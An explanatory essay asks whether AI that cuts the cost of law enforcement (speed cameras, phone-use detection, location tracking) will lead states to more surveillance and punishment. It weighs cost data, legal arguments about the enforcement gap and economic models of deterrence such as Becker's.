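# Will cheaper AI enforcement lead states to use more coercion?

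## How enforcement works and what AI makes cheaper

Law enforcement means finding people who break a state's rules and penalizing them. It has always needed many people, including officers to watch, clerks to keep files, judges to decide cases and guards to hold prisoners. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of this work. Software checks roadside photographs for drivers holding phones, reads number plates, compares faces with police watchlists and drafts official letters. Agencies that once paid staff for these tasks can do far more of them on the same budget.

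People disagree about whether cheaper enforcement will lead governments to punish and control people more. One view is that expense has long restrained states and that cheap surveillance removes this restraint. Economists of crime answer that people offend less when they expect the police to catch them, so better detection may leave fewer offenses to punish. Others argue that voters, legislatures and budgets determine how much enforcement a society gets, whatever surveillance costs. Judging between these views requires knowing how a penalty comes about and which parts of that process AI has made cheap.

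### From the offence to the payment

Every penalty comes at the end of an enforcement chain, in which somebody detects an offence, identifies the person responsible, decides the case, imposes the penalty and collects it. Penalties, or sanctions, range from fines and debt notices to arrest and prison.

To enforce a speed limit the traditional way, an officer parks beside the road with a radar gun and waits. When a car passes too fast, the officer follows it, pulls it over, checks the licence and decides what to do. A simple stop takes 8 to 10 minutes, according to a Police Magazine article promoting a vendor's ticketing software. Waiting and driving take up much of the rest of the shift. Alex Guirguis, whose company connects ticketed drivers with lawyers, said in a Honolulu story carried by Newsday (2026) that a typical officer writes 30 to 50 traffic tickets a day.

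A police officer who stops a driver often also decides whether to penalize them. California requires its police to record every stop, and a draft of the *2027 Annual RIPA Report* (2026), from the state's Racial and Identity Profiling Advisory Board, counts 5.49 million stops in 2025, 86 percent of them for traffic violations. Officers ended 48 percent of all stops with a citation and 35 percent with only a warning.

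Speed cameras change the early steps of enforcement more than the later ones. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Annual Cost to Rent Speed Enforcement Cameras for Deployment in Colorado* (2026) describes how they work in three Colorado mountain towns that installed them in late 2025. The camera photographs the rear plate, AI reads it, the vendor's staff check the result, the town's police check it again, and the vehicle's owner receives a citation by mail. No officer has to wait by the road or chase the driver. Because the citation goes to the owner, identification only requires looking up the plate.

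Two of the towns, Avon and Glenwood Springs, rent their cameras for $2,000 each a month. This is a fixed cost, which a town owes no matter how many speeders the camera records. Of each $40 citation, $12 goes to the vendor for processing. This is a marginal cost, the cost of handling one more case. Police patrols also have fixed costs, such as cars and training, but each extra ticket takes more of an officer's time, so doubling the tickets means paying for roughly double the hours.

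Camera programmes still pay for a lot of human time. In Alexandria, Virginia, a special police officer must investigate each violation and gets through about 65 a day, according to the City of Alexandria's *FY 2026 Proposed Operating Budget & CIP Budget Questions & Answers* (2025). Over an eight-hour day, that is a little more than seven minutes per violation, which is not much faster than a roadside stop. Cameras save the time officers would spend between stops, and they can record a second speeder while the first is still in view. Alexandria's six cameras and five officers cost about $755,000 a year and produce about 52,000 violations, or roughly $14.50 each (a slight overestimate, since the same officers also run the red-light cameras). The city estimates that six more cameras would need four more staff, so its costs rise in steps as the number of violations grows.

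AI changes the later steps of enforcement, such as hearings and collection, the least. The Hawaii Department of Transportation's *Notice of Traffic Infraction* (2025) gives the recipient of a camera ticket 21 days to ask for a hearing before a judge. A driver who denies the infraction and disagrees with the ruling can then request a trial. Fines can also go uncollected. New Kent County, Virginia, issued more than 71,000 camera citations in a year, and Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *New traffic camera law raises concerns about court workload* (2026) reports that 35,000 went unpaid and that the county did not pursue them in court. The Copper Courier found that drivers in Phoenix had paid only about one in ten of the 65,371 citations that the city's new cameras had produced by 30 July 2026. Some of that shortfall is delay, because ticketing began only in late March.

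### The enforcement gap

Most speeders never enter the chain. The enforcement gap is the difference between what the law forbids and what the state punishes in practice, and Honolulu is an unusually clear example. During a five-month trial in 2025, the city's new speed cameras recorded more than 500,000 speeding drivers, who received warnings by post. Civil Beat's *Honolulu Traffic Cams Catch Speeders. But Most Don't Get Tickets* (2026) reported that the state issued 17 speeding tickets in the four months after formal enforcement began.

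The cameras were working, but state officials had raised the enforcement threshold, which is how far past a legal limit someone must go before the system issues a penalty. Hawaii law permits camera tickets from 11 miles per hour over the limit, but court dockets showed that the drivers fined so far had exceeded the limit by more than 20. The state's transportation director had told lawmakers that 17 cameras at full capacity would generate over 60,000 citations a month, compared with the 3,000 to 4,000 that Honolulu police normally write. At Alexandria's pace, 60,000 citations a month would require about 46 reviewers, and the Honolulu police had assigned three. Officials feared that the surge would overwhelm the courts as well, and they plan to lower the threshold as capacity grows.

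Enforcement gaps usually come from a shortage of staff, and their size changes with police activity. The University of Minnesota Center for Transportation Studies' *Traffic Safety Violations Disposition Analysis* found that police enforcement of speeding in Minnesota fell by more than 60 percent between 2017 and 2022, and that much of the wider decline in citations came after the start of the pandemic. Legal scholars treat the shortage as permanent. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes enforcement as "necessarily selective" because no agency can investigate every technical violation.

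Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that most laws developed "in anticipation of only partial enforcement". A speed limit of 25 is tolerable partly because hardly anyone expects a ticket at 27. Lawmakers can pick a blunt number and rely on officers to overlook a trivial violation or a driver rushing to a hospital. Low odds of detection are also a reason to set high fines, a trade-off economists have modeled formally since the 1960s. And a legislature has less reason to avoid a broad prohibition when everyone understands that the police will enforce it only occasionally.

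The gap spares people, but it also leaves officials to choose whom to spare. *Law Proofing the Future* accepts that this discretion may be a practical necessity but calls it a "deep structural vulnerability", because officials can apply it with bias or in their own interest. Closing the gap would remove some of that discretion. It would also mean that rules written with occasional enforcement in mind were enforced every time. In the limiting case, called perfect enforcement, every breach of a rule is detected and punished. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, argues that AI could make perfect enforcement possible for the first time and that the change would probably be for the worse, partly because it would leave no room for civil disobedience.

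Some newer laws already make allowances for better detection. Hawaii has its 11-mile margin, and the Colorado towns likewise cite only drivers going at least 10 miles per hour over the limit. Virginia's speed-zone camera tickets add no points to a licence and are not reported to insurers. Older rules, written with a patrol car in mind, often have no such allowance, so a sudden fall in the cost of detection would affect them most.

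### Which steps AI makes cheaper

Traffic cameras are older than the current wave of AI. New York has had them at red lights since 1992, and measuring a car's speed needs only radar. AI adds the ability to recognise things that people previously had to spot themselves. In Queensland, Australia, roadside cameras photograph drivers, and image-recognition software looks for phones in hands and unfastened seatbelts. In 2024 the software made 208.4 million assessments and passed on 2.7 million of them, reducing the number that needed human review by 98.7 percent, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025).

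If a person needed ten seconds to look at each photograph, checking all 208 million would take about 580,000 hours, the work of more than 300 full-time staff. Checking the 2.7 million that remained after the software screened them would take about 7,500 hours, or four people. Probably no government would have paid 300 people to look at photographs of windscreens, so the software made a new kind of enforcement affordable rather than just making an existing task cheaper.

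Someone at the vendor still reviews each possible offence, and the state revenue office reviews it again before issuing a fine. iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reports 114,000 fines for the year, which works out at about 24 vendor reviews per fine. The auditors say the high number of reviews allows more checking while the system's accuracy improves, so the ratio may well fall.

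The savings are best documented for reading number plates and spotting phones. The same recognition techniques work on faces. Queensland's police are testing software that cross-checks images of possible offenders, and other forces use live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist in real time. AI can also transcribe speech. Queensland's health service is testing a tool for conversations between clinicians and patients, and a similar tool could as easily transcribe a police interview or an intercepted call.

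AI is also changing office work. The Queensland government's own chatbot summarises documents and drafts communications, and nearly 19,000 public servants had used it by June 2025. It was built as a general assistant, not for enforcement, but much of the work of preparing a penalty notice or a reply to an appeal is summarising a file and drafting a letter. Kolt notes that some American federal judges have used AI to research case law and draft opinions. He also expects AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to search for tax evasion and for fraud in government payments, which largely involves linking records held by different offices. The evidence for speech, record-linking and appeals shows what the software can do but, unlike the camera contracts, does not include prices. Cheaper drafting may also help drivers, who can use the same tools to contest their tickets.

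People remain involved in enforcement for legal or physical reasons, and the reason affects how long they will stay involved. Software could send Alexandria's violations straight to the printer, but the rules require an officer to look at each one, and a legislature could change those rules. Hearings before a judge are also required by law, though constitutions often protect them more firmly. Stopping a car, searching a flat, arresting somebody who resists and holding a prisoner overnight take officers, vehicles and cells, which better image recognition does not supply. AI therefore lowers the cost of fines and notices much more than the cost of custody.

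### People watched, sanctions imposed, total burden

People arguing about whether AI will bring "more enforcement" often conflate the number of people watched, the number of sanctions imposed, and the total burden, which is the number of sanctions multiplied by their average severity.

A hypothetical town with one patrol car installs cameras. The effect depends on the size of the fine and on how drivers react.

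| | Patrol car | Cameras, small fine | Cameras, old fine | Cameras, old fine, drivers slow down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People watched per month | 2,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sanctions per month | 100 | 500 | 500 | 80 |
| Cost of each to the driver | $300 | $40 | $300 | $300 |
| Total burden per month | $30,000 | $20,000 | $150,000 | $24,000 |

The town watches fifty times as many people in all three camera columns. With a small fine, sanctions rise fivefold and the burden falls by a third. If the council keeps the old fine, sanctions and the burden both rise fivefold. If drivers respond strongly enough, both fall below their starting levels. Someone worried about privacy and someone worried about household budgets could both be right in reaching opposite verdicts on the same town.

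After San Francisco switched on its speed cameras in 2025, speeding citations rose from just over 26,000 to 122,000 (Carscoops, 2026), while the city's transport agency found that speeding at the camera sites had fallen by 70 percent after six months. Citations could rise while speeding fell because the police had previously ticketed only a small share of speeders.

Total burden is the hardest of the three to calculate because dollars and nights in jail have no common unit. Losing $100 also burdens a poor household more than a rich one, and a fine that a county never tries to collect is less of a burden than its face value suggests.

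Counting sanctions also misses a good deal of coercion. A state coerces people when it threatens or restricts them, whether or not it then punishes them. Honolulu's half a million warning letters were threats, but a count of tickets leaves them out. In California in 2025, officers detained people at the kerbside or in a patrol car in 10.6 percent of stops and handcuffed them in 9.3 percent. Detaining or handcuffing someone is coercive even if the officer then lets them go.

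Coercion is even harder to measure because threats that work leave no record. There is no record of the driver who slows down near a camera or the person who stays away from a protest for fear that the police will film it. A state may therefore report zero sanctions because it does nothing or because everyone is afraid to disobey it. Coercion that the state does use is counted only if someone records it. California can report how often its officers use handcuffs because a 2015 law requires them to record it, but a place without such a law may have no figure to compare.

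## The case that high cost has limited what states enforce

Legislators have never needed to forbid some kinds of policing, because no police force could afford them. Justice Samuel Alito made this point in the Supreme Court's *US v. Jones* (2012), after agents had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that restricts searches and seizures. The majority objected to the agents attaching a device to someone's property, while Alito, writing for four justices, objected to the weeks of tracking. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, and only an unusually important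 case would have justified the expense.

On this account, expense also led the police to focus on serious crimes. Alito left open whether weeks of GPS tracking would count as a search in investigations of extraordinary offences, because the police might have paid to follow those suspects even without GPS. With a cheap tracker, the police can follow a petty thief as easily as a murder suspect.

People who worry about cheap enforcement usually predict that states will watch and punish more once it costs less, and think this would be bad. Someone can hold either belief without the other. A road-safety campaigner might expect far more speeding tickets and welcome them, while a philosopher might oppose full enforcement in principle but doubt that any state will ever attempt it. Data on the cost and amount of enforcement can test the prediction, but whether more enforcement would be bad depends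 on what good comes from enforcing laws only partly.

### What it costs to follow a car

Alito gave no figures for the costs he described, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) provided some in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They assumed that federal agents wanted to follow a car secretly and continuously through a city and its suburbs, and counted only the marginal cost of learning where it was.

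An FBI agent of average experience cost about $131,000 a year in pay and benefits and worked 2,600 hours, which comes to $50 an hour. Bankston and Soltani assumed that following a car unnoticed takes five agents in five cars, enough to cover every direction the suspect might turn. Running each car adds about $5 an hour, for a total of $275 an hour. With a GPS device, two agents spend an hour fitting it and another hour removing it, and the tracking service charges about $40 a month. A phone company can locate a suspect's phone without any agent going near the suspect.

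| Method | What the police pay for | 28 days | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert car pursuit | Five agents in five cars | $184,800 | $275 |
| Radio beeper | Two agents in one car, plus fitting the beeper | $70,760 | $105 |
| Phone, through T-Mobile | $100 a day | $2,800 | $4.17 |
| GPS tracker | Four hours of agents' time and a monthly fee | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone, through Sprint | $30 a month | $30 | $0.04 |

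Bankston and Soltani estimate that, over four weeks, a covert car pursuit costs 770 times as much as a GPS tracker. Their lowest estimate is the least robust, because it depends on a flat monthly fee that Sprint charged in 2009. Over a single day, the same service costs $1.25 an hour. They also left out the price of the equipment and the time spent studying the results. Studying four weeks of a thousand people's movements would have taken a roomful of analysts. AI can now do much of that work, so the cost of analysis has probably fallen since they wrote.

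They also calculated how many agents the FBI would need to replace its GPS devices with the old method. It had about 3,000 devices in use when the Court decided *Jones*. Following 3,000 cars with five agents each would take 15,000 agents working around the clock, and the FBI had only 13,785. If agents worked 50-hour weeks, it would take about 50,000.

### A tenfold fall as a warning sign

Bankston and Soltani built on arguments by two legal scholars. Harry Surden had argued that physical and technical obstacles can protect people much as legal rights do, and that new technology can remove this protection without any legislature voting on it. Orin Kerr had argued that judges tighten the Fourth Amendment when new tools give the police more power and relax it when new tools help criminals. To give judges a numerical test for when to tighten it, Bankston and Soltani proposed that using a new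 technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs no more than a tenth as much as the old one. American courts use the "reasonable expectation of privacy" standard to decide whether the police have carried out a search.

Bankston and Soltani's rule fits the Court's earlier decisions. In the 1980s the justices let police follow cars on public roads with radio beepers, which still need agents nearby and cost well over a third as much as a covert pursuit. GPS tracking over four weeks costs about one three-hundredth as much as a beeper. The rule also spares judges from guessing what ordinary people expect the police to be able to do. Bankston and Soltani admit that setting the threshold at a factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary, and they offer cost as one measure among several.

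The test compares each technique only with the one before it, so it can miss a large drop in cost that happens in steps. If three new techniques in a row each cost a fifth as much as the last, the cost falls 125-fold and all three pass. AI may well cut costs gradually like this, as each year's software needs a little less human checking.

In *The Cost of Surveillance*, Soltani warned that once the price of surveillance nears zero, outdated laws will be the only limit left. This assumes that price was the main limit on the police.

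### Whether cheap tracking led to more tracking

Bankston and Soltani estimated what tracking costs, but not how often the police do it. Phone companies publish counts of the legal demands they receive, which give some idea of how often. AT&T received 37,839 demands for location information in 2013, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *AT&T's First Transparency Report Reveals Warrantless Demands for Customer Data*. AT&T's *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2025 lists 72,197 for those six months. At that pace the company would receive about 144,000 a year, nearly four times the 2013 figure. Its legal demands of all kinds fell over the same period, from about 302,000 a year to about 272,000.

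AT&T's *Transparency Report* (2020), which covers the second half of 2019, allows a comparison between matching half-years.

| Demands to AT&T | July–December 2019 | July–December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past locations | 38,253 | 49,041 | up 28% |
| Real-time location | 8,615 | 15,543 | up 80% |
| Every phone near a cell tower | 1,289 | 7,613 | up almost sixfold |
| All location demands | 48,157 | 72,197 | up 50% |
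| All legal demands | 124,147 | 135,842 | up 9% |

Police asked for locations more often even as stricter law made each request harder to make. At least 21,000 of the 2013 demands came without a warrant. After later court rulings on location data, AT&T now requires a warrant for past and real-time locations except in emergencies, and at least a court order for tower searches.

This fits the prediction, though lower cost may not be the only reason. People do more on their phones than they did in 2013, which makes location records useful in more cases, and detectives have had years to learn what to ask for. AT&T's customer numbers and counting methods may also have changed. The price of tracking a suspect fell most steeply when police could replace a team of cars with a request to a phone company, which was before AT&T's first count. Bankston and Soltani do not estimate how many suspects the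 police used to tail.

The counts are also a poor measure of how many people the police watched. In a tower search, the phone company hands over every number that connected to a tower, or was near a particular place, during a set period. AT&T ran 29,997 of these searches in the second half of 2025, covering an average of 1 hour 18 minutes each. It does not record how many phone numbers it gave out. T-Mobile's *Transparency Report for 2025* (2026) lists 377,690 location requests, more than the combined total of warrants, court orders and emergency requests the company received. T-Mobile counts a warrant several times if it asks for several kinds of location data, and some of the requests came from rescuers looking for a missing person.

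Cheap tracking has not become universal either. Alito cited a count of over 322 million wireless devices in the United States in 2011. Leaving tower searches aside, even several times AT&T's yearly total would cover only a small share of them. An officer has to write each warrant application, a judge has to approve it, and someone has to use the results. T-Mobile charged $100 a day in 2009 and no longer seeks payment for most court orders, subpoenas and emergency requests, but police time still costs money.

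Wiretaps are a rough comparison because they have stayed expensive. The average one cost $41,119 in 2013, according to Drug War Facts' *Average Cost of Wiretaps in the US, 2013*, and $92,963 in 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* (neither figure is adjusted for inflation). Judges authorized 4,148 wiretaps in 2015 and 1,735 in 2025. In 2013, the average cost fell by 18 percent while the number of wiretaps rose by 5 percent, according to International Business Times' *Phone Wiretaps Increase As Cost Of Warrants Drops by 25%* (2014).

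Other causes also complicate this comparison. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts attributes part of the latest drop to the Drug Enforcement Administration clearing a backlog of cases in 2024, and part to government shutdowns and changed priorities. Encryption has also made wiretaps less useful. Officials encountered it in 525 of the wiretaps reported for 2025 and could not read the messages in 486 of them. Detectives may have turned to location data instead, but they gave up wiretaps only in the low thousands, while AT&T received about 100,000 more location demands a year, so most of the new tracking can't have replaced wiretaps.

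These counts support a modest version of the prediction, in which police track more people when tracking is cheap, and legal procedure slows them down. They do not show whether the extra tracking led to more arrests or penalties.

### What the enforcement gap is good for

Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that slow and expensive enforcement has benefits. In an earlier experiment, they found that an automated system that sampled a car's speed continuously could issue a typical driver more than 500 tickets during a one-hour commute. Police had at most two cars watching that route on any given day, and often none.

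No government would run a system that way, but the example shows how much the written rules leave undecided. An officer will write one ticket for ten minutes of speeding, so a legislature does not have to decide whether that is one offence or a hundred. Once software counts the offences, somebody has to decide, and it may be a programmer.

Programmers must also decide in advance which excuses count, and they cannot foresee them all. Hartzog and colleagues give the example of a person under a restraining order whose only way home is over a bridge inside the forbidden area. A police officer would probably recognize the problem, but software would record a breach.

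One proposal is to divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and to deliberately keep or add human effort in one whenever an agency automates another. If cameras do the watching, for example, people should judge the results or hear the appeals. In one example, a police officer in Modesto, California, checked about 40 possible red-light violations each morning and rejected about a fifth of them because of blurred photographs or other doubts. Iowa City banned automated traffic enforcement unless an officer was present, saw the violation and issued the ticket on the spot. The Modesto check removes weak cases while keeping most of the savings from the cameras, nearly all of which Iowa City's rule gives up.

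Human review protects people only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the software. Hartzog and colleagues themselves cite research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer even when one suspects it is malfunctioning. The Modesto officer evidently resisted this bias, but he had a few hours to review 40 cases, and an officer with hundreds to review might not resist it.

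In *AI and Microdirectives*, published on Schneier on Security, security technologist Bruce Schneier and Jon Penney imagine a world with very little of this friction, where AI systems both interpret and enforce the law. The systems send each person instructions for their current situation, such as how fast to drive to work or what they may say online. The legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett call such instructions microdirectives. If someone ignores one, the system records it and prosecutors use the record as evidence. There would be so many instructions that no defendant could read all the relevant ones, let alone check how the software arrived at them. Defendants already face a small version of this problem with breathalyzers, because they struggle to get access to the source code even though courts have found serious flaws in the devices.

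Schneier and Penney's closest existing example of automated legal orders is the copyright takedown notice. Software searches the internet for copied material and automatically sends orders to remove it or show that it is lawful. These notices show that automated legal orders are practical, but copyright owners send most of them, so they are weaker evidence of what governments would choose to do. There is better evidence of how such orders affect the people who receive them. Penney's empirical studies found that personal legal threats from an authority can make people less willing to speak or act freely. He and Schneier would limit automated orders to routine administration where basic rights are not at stake.

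The legal scholar W. Robert Thomas argues in *Does the State Have an Obligation Not to Enforce the Law?* that states have a duty to stop short of what he calls maximal enforcement, a very high rate of enforcement across the whole of the law. One of his reasons is that it would take money from roads and other public services. AI weakens this reason, since cheaper enforcement takes less money from other services. His other reasons do not depend on cost. He thinks constant enforcement would be oppressive and would treat citizens as criminals in waiting. He also thinks it would be self-defeating, because people who obey mainly from fear lose sight of better reasons to obey, and research in social psychology suggests that voluntary compliance works better than forced compliance.

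Thomas also argues that societies need some lawbreaking to find out which laws are bad. Americans could judge marijuana for themselves partly because the police did not catch most people who tried it. Laws against sodomy went largely unenforced in later years, which made it easier for gay couples to live together openly, and their neighbours' attitudes changed. He presents the link between weak enforcement and changing attitudes as plausible rather than proven. It would be hard to test, because attitudes also influence how strictly the police enforce a law.

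This kind of lawbreaking differs from civil disobedience, although critics of perfect enforcement often defend both. Martin Luther King Jr. held that people who break an unjust law should do so openly and accept the penalty. Punishing every breach would not stop these protesters, though each protest would bring a penalty. It would stop people who experiment quietly and depend on nobody noticing. Technology that makes an offence impossible, such as a car that will not start for a drunk driver, would stop both groups.

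### The reply that enforcement should treat everyone alike

The enforcement gap has not benefited everyone equally. After a police officer killed the teenager Michael Brown in 2014, the US Justice Department investigated the police in Ferguson, Missouri, and found that they had used jaywalking laws disproportionately against Black residents. Unequal enforcement also weakens the argument from experimentation. As Thomas acknowledges, college-educated white Americans were best placed to ignore the drug laws safely, and courts still convict young Black men of drug crimes at disproportionate rates, although drug use varies little between racial groups.

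One remedy is to enforce such laws against everybody. Thomas notes that nobody could then complain of being singled out. Hartzog and colleagues concede that keeping human discretion means keeping its problems. They cite the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh, who points out that police often stop drivers for a minor violation to look for evidence of something else. Police have no such chance to search the car when a camera records the violation and the ticket comes by mail.

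The lawyer Steven Foster sets out a fuller case for perfect enforcement in Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement*, before rejecting it. The argument is that machines would apply the law in the same way to Americans of every background. Voters ticketed for driving one mile per hour over the speed limit would demand a higher one, and legislators would have to repair or repeal the many laws that people tolerate only because the police ignore them. Foster objects that people who are always watched stop practising their own judgement, and that a future tyrant would inherit the enforcement system. The second worry applies even if the present government is fair and the laws are good.

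Thomas doubts that strict enforcement would even be equal. Senior managers in large companies are hard to prosecute because so many people share in each decision, and wealthy defendants can afford to delay. Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos, stayed out of prison for nearly five years after her indictment, while defendants who cannot pay bail sometimes plead guilty to crimes they did not commit. Cameras and record-matching software would do little to change this. They work best on offences that show up in a photograph or as a mismatch in a database, so a state that relied on them could treat all speeding drivers alike and still punish drivers far more reliably than executives.

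## The case that cheaper detection can mean less punishment

The fear that cheap surveillance will bring more punishment is easiest to defend if people keep breaking the law as often as before. In the earlier example of a town that installs cameras, the total burden could rise or fall, depending on the fine and how drivers reacted. Economists who study crime have worked out how strongly people must react for the burden to fall, and when a state has reason to lower its penalties.

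### Becker's model

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker asked how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders it should leave unpunished. Catching and punishing people takes money and time, so at some point preventing one more offence costs society more than the offence would.

Becker treated breaking the law like any other choice. People commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do with their time and money. A higher chance of conviction or a heavier penalty makes the offence less attractive, so the total number of offences falls when either rises. The state then sets both to make the total loss to society, L, as small as possible:

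L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| O | The number of offences |
| p | The detection probability, the share of offences that the state finds and penalises |
| f | The severity of the penalty, in money (for prison, lost earnings plus the value the prisoner puts on freedom) |
| D(O) | The harm that offences do to others, minus what offenders gain from them |
| C(p, O) | The cost of police, courts and equipment |
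| b | What a penalty costs society for each dollar it costs the offender |

In the last term, p × O is the number of sanctions, so p × f × O is the total burden on offenders, and b converts that burden into a loss to society. For fines, b is about zero, because someone else receives the money the offender loses. For prison, b is above one, because nobody gains what the prisoner loses and taxpayers also pay for guards and buildings. Punishment therefore counts as a loss, so a state that followed Becker's advice would never want more of it for its own sake.

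When detection is expensive, the state can save money by catching few people and punishing them severely. A 1 in 100 chance of a $10,000 fine and a 1 in 10 chance of a $1,000 fine both cost an offender $100 on average. They would equally deter people who are indifferent to risk, but the state has to catch only a tenth as many offenders with the larger fine. Becker thought these savings might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries convicted few offenders and punished them harshly.

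Cheaper detection weakens the reason for harsh punishment. Becker separated the cost of catching a larger share of offenders from the cost that each additional offence imposes on police and courts. If catching a larger share becomes cheaper, the state should do so, punish somewhat less and accept fewer offences. If each offence becomes cheaper to deal with, the state has less reason to prevent it, so the best share to catch and the best level of punishment both fall. Roughly, a camera that watches a road all day lowers the cost of catching more speeders, while software that drafts penalty notices also lowers the cost of dealing with each one. Since better technology usually reduces both costs, Becker concluded that it lowers the best level of punishment but may or may not raise the best share to catch.

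He was describing what a state ought to do, but he also suggested that the argument might explain why punishments had grown milder as policing improved. American history since then fits that explanation badly, because punishment grew harsher while police technology improved. Durlauf and Nagin (2009) report in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment* that the US imprisonment rate rose about fivefold from the early 1970s, and the reviews they cite attribute the rise much more to harsher policy than to rising crime.

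### What a tenfold rise in detection does

Whether better detection raises the number of sanctions depends on the elasticity of offending, written e here, which is the percentage by which offences fall when expected punishment rises by one percent. Suppose that offences depend only on the expected penalty, p × f, so that

O = k × (p × f)^(−e)

where k is a constant that reflects, for example, how many drivers a town has. Sanctions are p × O. If the state leaves f alone, offences vary as p^(−e), and sanctions vary as p × p^(−e), which is p^(1−e). When e is below 1, offences fall more slowly than detection improves, and sanctions rise. When e is above 1, they fall.

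A hypothetical town has 100,000 speeding offences a month, and its police catch 1 percent of speeders and fine them $300 each. Cameras then raise the share caught to 10 percent.

| | Offences | Sanctions | Total burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cameras | 100,000 | 1,000 | $300,000 |
| With cameras, e = 0.5 | 31,600 | 3,160 | $949,000 |
| With cameras, e = 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | $300,000 |
| With cameras, e = 1.5 | 3,160 | 316 | $95,000 |
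| With cameras and a $30 fine, any e | 100,000 | 10,000 | $300,000 |

In the last row, the council cuts the fine to a tenth, so the expected penalty stays at $3. Drivers speed as often as before, so the road is no safer. But ten times as many of them pay a tenth as much, so the burden no longer falls on an unlucky few.

A council could also choose a fine in between, such as $100. With e at 0.5, offences would fall to about 55,000 and the total burden would rise to about $548,000. If drivers care only about the product of p and f, the total burden varies as (p × f)^(1−e), so when e is below 1, every increase in the expected penalty reduces speeding but increases the total burden.

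Durlauf and Nagin apply the same dividing line to prisons and credit it to work by Alfred Blumstein and Nagin in 1978. They compare the result to the Laffer curve, the hill-shaped relation between tax rates and tax revenue. A country that threatened no one with prison would have no prisoners, however much crime it had. It would also have none if punishment were severe and certain enough to deter everyone. As enforcement increases, a state that starts with almost none may punish more people before it punishes fewer. Queensland may be in this position with its ban on using phones while driving.

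Most studies measure how crime responds to police numbers, since the probability of detection is hard to observe. In Durlauf and Nagin's summary, 10 percent more police presence reduces crime by roughly 3 percent, an elasticity of 0.3. If that figure also applied to the probability of detection, a tenfold rise in detection would multiply sanctions by five. Two studies of American cities put the elasticity near 1 for violent crime and near 0.3 for property crime. Another study used the terrorism alerts in Washington, D.C., which reportedly increased the number of police on the streets by half, and also found an elasticity of 0.3.

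These estimates probably understate how people respond to detection itself. Hiring 10 percent more officers may raise the chance of an arrest by much less than 10 percent. If it raised p by only 3 percent, and crime fell by 3 percent, the elasticity with respect to p would be 1. The estimates also come from changes of 10 or 50 percent in police numbers, so they may not hold for a tenfold change in p. The response varies by offence too. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, street robberies rose sharply but fraud changed much less, presumably because visible patrols had done little to prevent it.

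Evidence suggests that automated detection increases enforcement while reducing violations. Axbard and Deng, in *Informed Enforcement*, studied China's introduction of real-time air pollution monitors. Officials took more action against local firms and targeted it better, and pollution fell. This fits an elasticity between 0 and 1. The effects came from officials who faced performance incentives, so cheap information may have little effect where officials aren't rewarded for using it.

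### Fines, prison and the price of an offence

In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005), Polinsky and Shavell show that if the police catch a fixed share of offenders and people are neutral about risk, the best fine is the harm divided by the probability of detection, or h/p. If littering does $50 of harm and the police catch one litterer in twenty, the fine should be $1,000. If cameras caught everyone, it should be $50.

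People who litter pay an average of $50 per offence either way, so a state that followed this rule would leave offences and the total burden unchanged as detection improved. It would impose more sanctions, but smaller ones. The gain would come from removing the element of chance. Most people dislike a small chance of a ruinous fine more than a small fine they are certain to pay, and Polinsky and Shavell show that for such people the best fine is below the maximum when detection is cheap enough. If detection were free, the state should catch everyone and fine them the amount of harm they did.

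When detection is expensive, the rule is harder to follow, and the state should use large fines and tolerate somewhat more offending than it would if catching people were free. Cheaper detection therefore gives it a reason to tolerate less, and the expected penalty may rise. Polinsky and Shavell think that society punishes too little in many areas. They cite an estimate that the expected fine for driving drunk was $12.82, in 1986 dollars, against expected harm of $47.77. The chance of arrest was about 3 in 1,000. Raising it to about 11 in 1,000 would bring the expected fine into line with the harm without any change in the law, but many more drunk drivers would be arrested unless the higher risk deterred many of them. An economist could consider this a clear improvement, because the economic case for better detection is a case for the right amount of punishment, which is only sometimes less.

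Cheap detection could reduce the burden of punishment most where it let states replace prison with fines. Polinsky and Shavell argue that a state should fine people as much as they can pay before it sends anyone to prison, because fines cost society much less. Prison becomes necessary when the right fine is more than offenders own. If the police solve one in twenty thefts that each do $500 of harm, the fine should be $10,000, which few thieves have. If they solve half, it should be $1,000, which some thieves could pay in instalments but many could not. Almost half of American jail inmates in a 1990s survey had earned less than $600 a month before their arrest.

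The best fine also depends on which costs a new technology changes. Polinsky and Shavell (1992), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, show that it rises with costs that depend on the number of offenders but does not directly depend on fixed costs. The Colorado towns that pay a vendor $12 to process each $40 citation therefore have a reason to include that $12 in the fine. If software cut the processing cost to $2, the best fine under this theory would be about $10 lower.

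### Certainty and severity

The argument so far has assumed that doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling its size. Becker noted that judges commonly believe the chance matters more, and later research supports this view. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes that people are deterred much more by the likelihood that the police will catch them than by what happens afterwards. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

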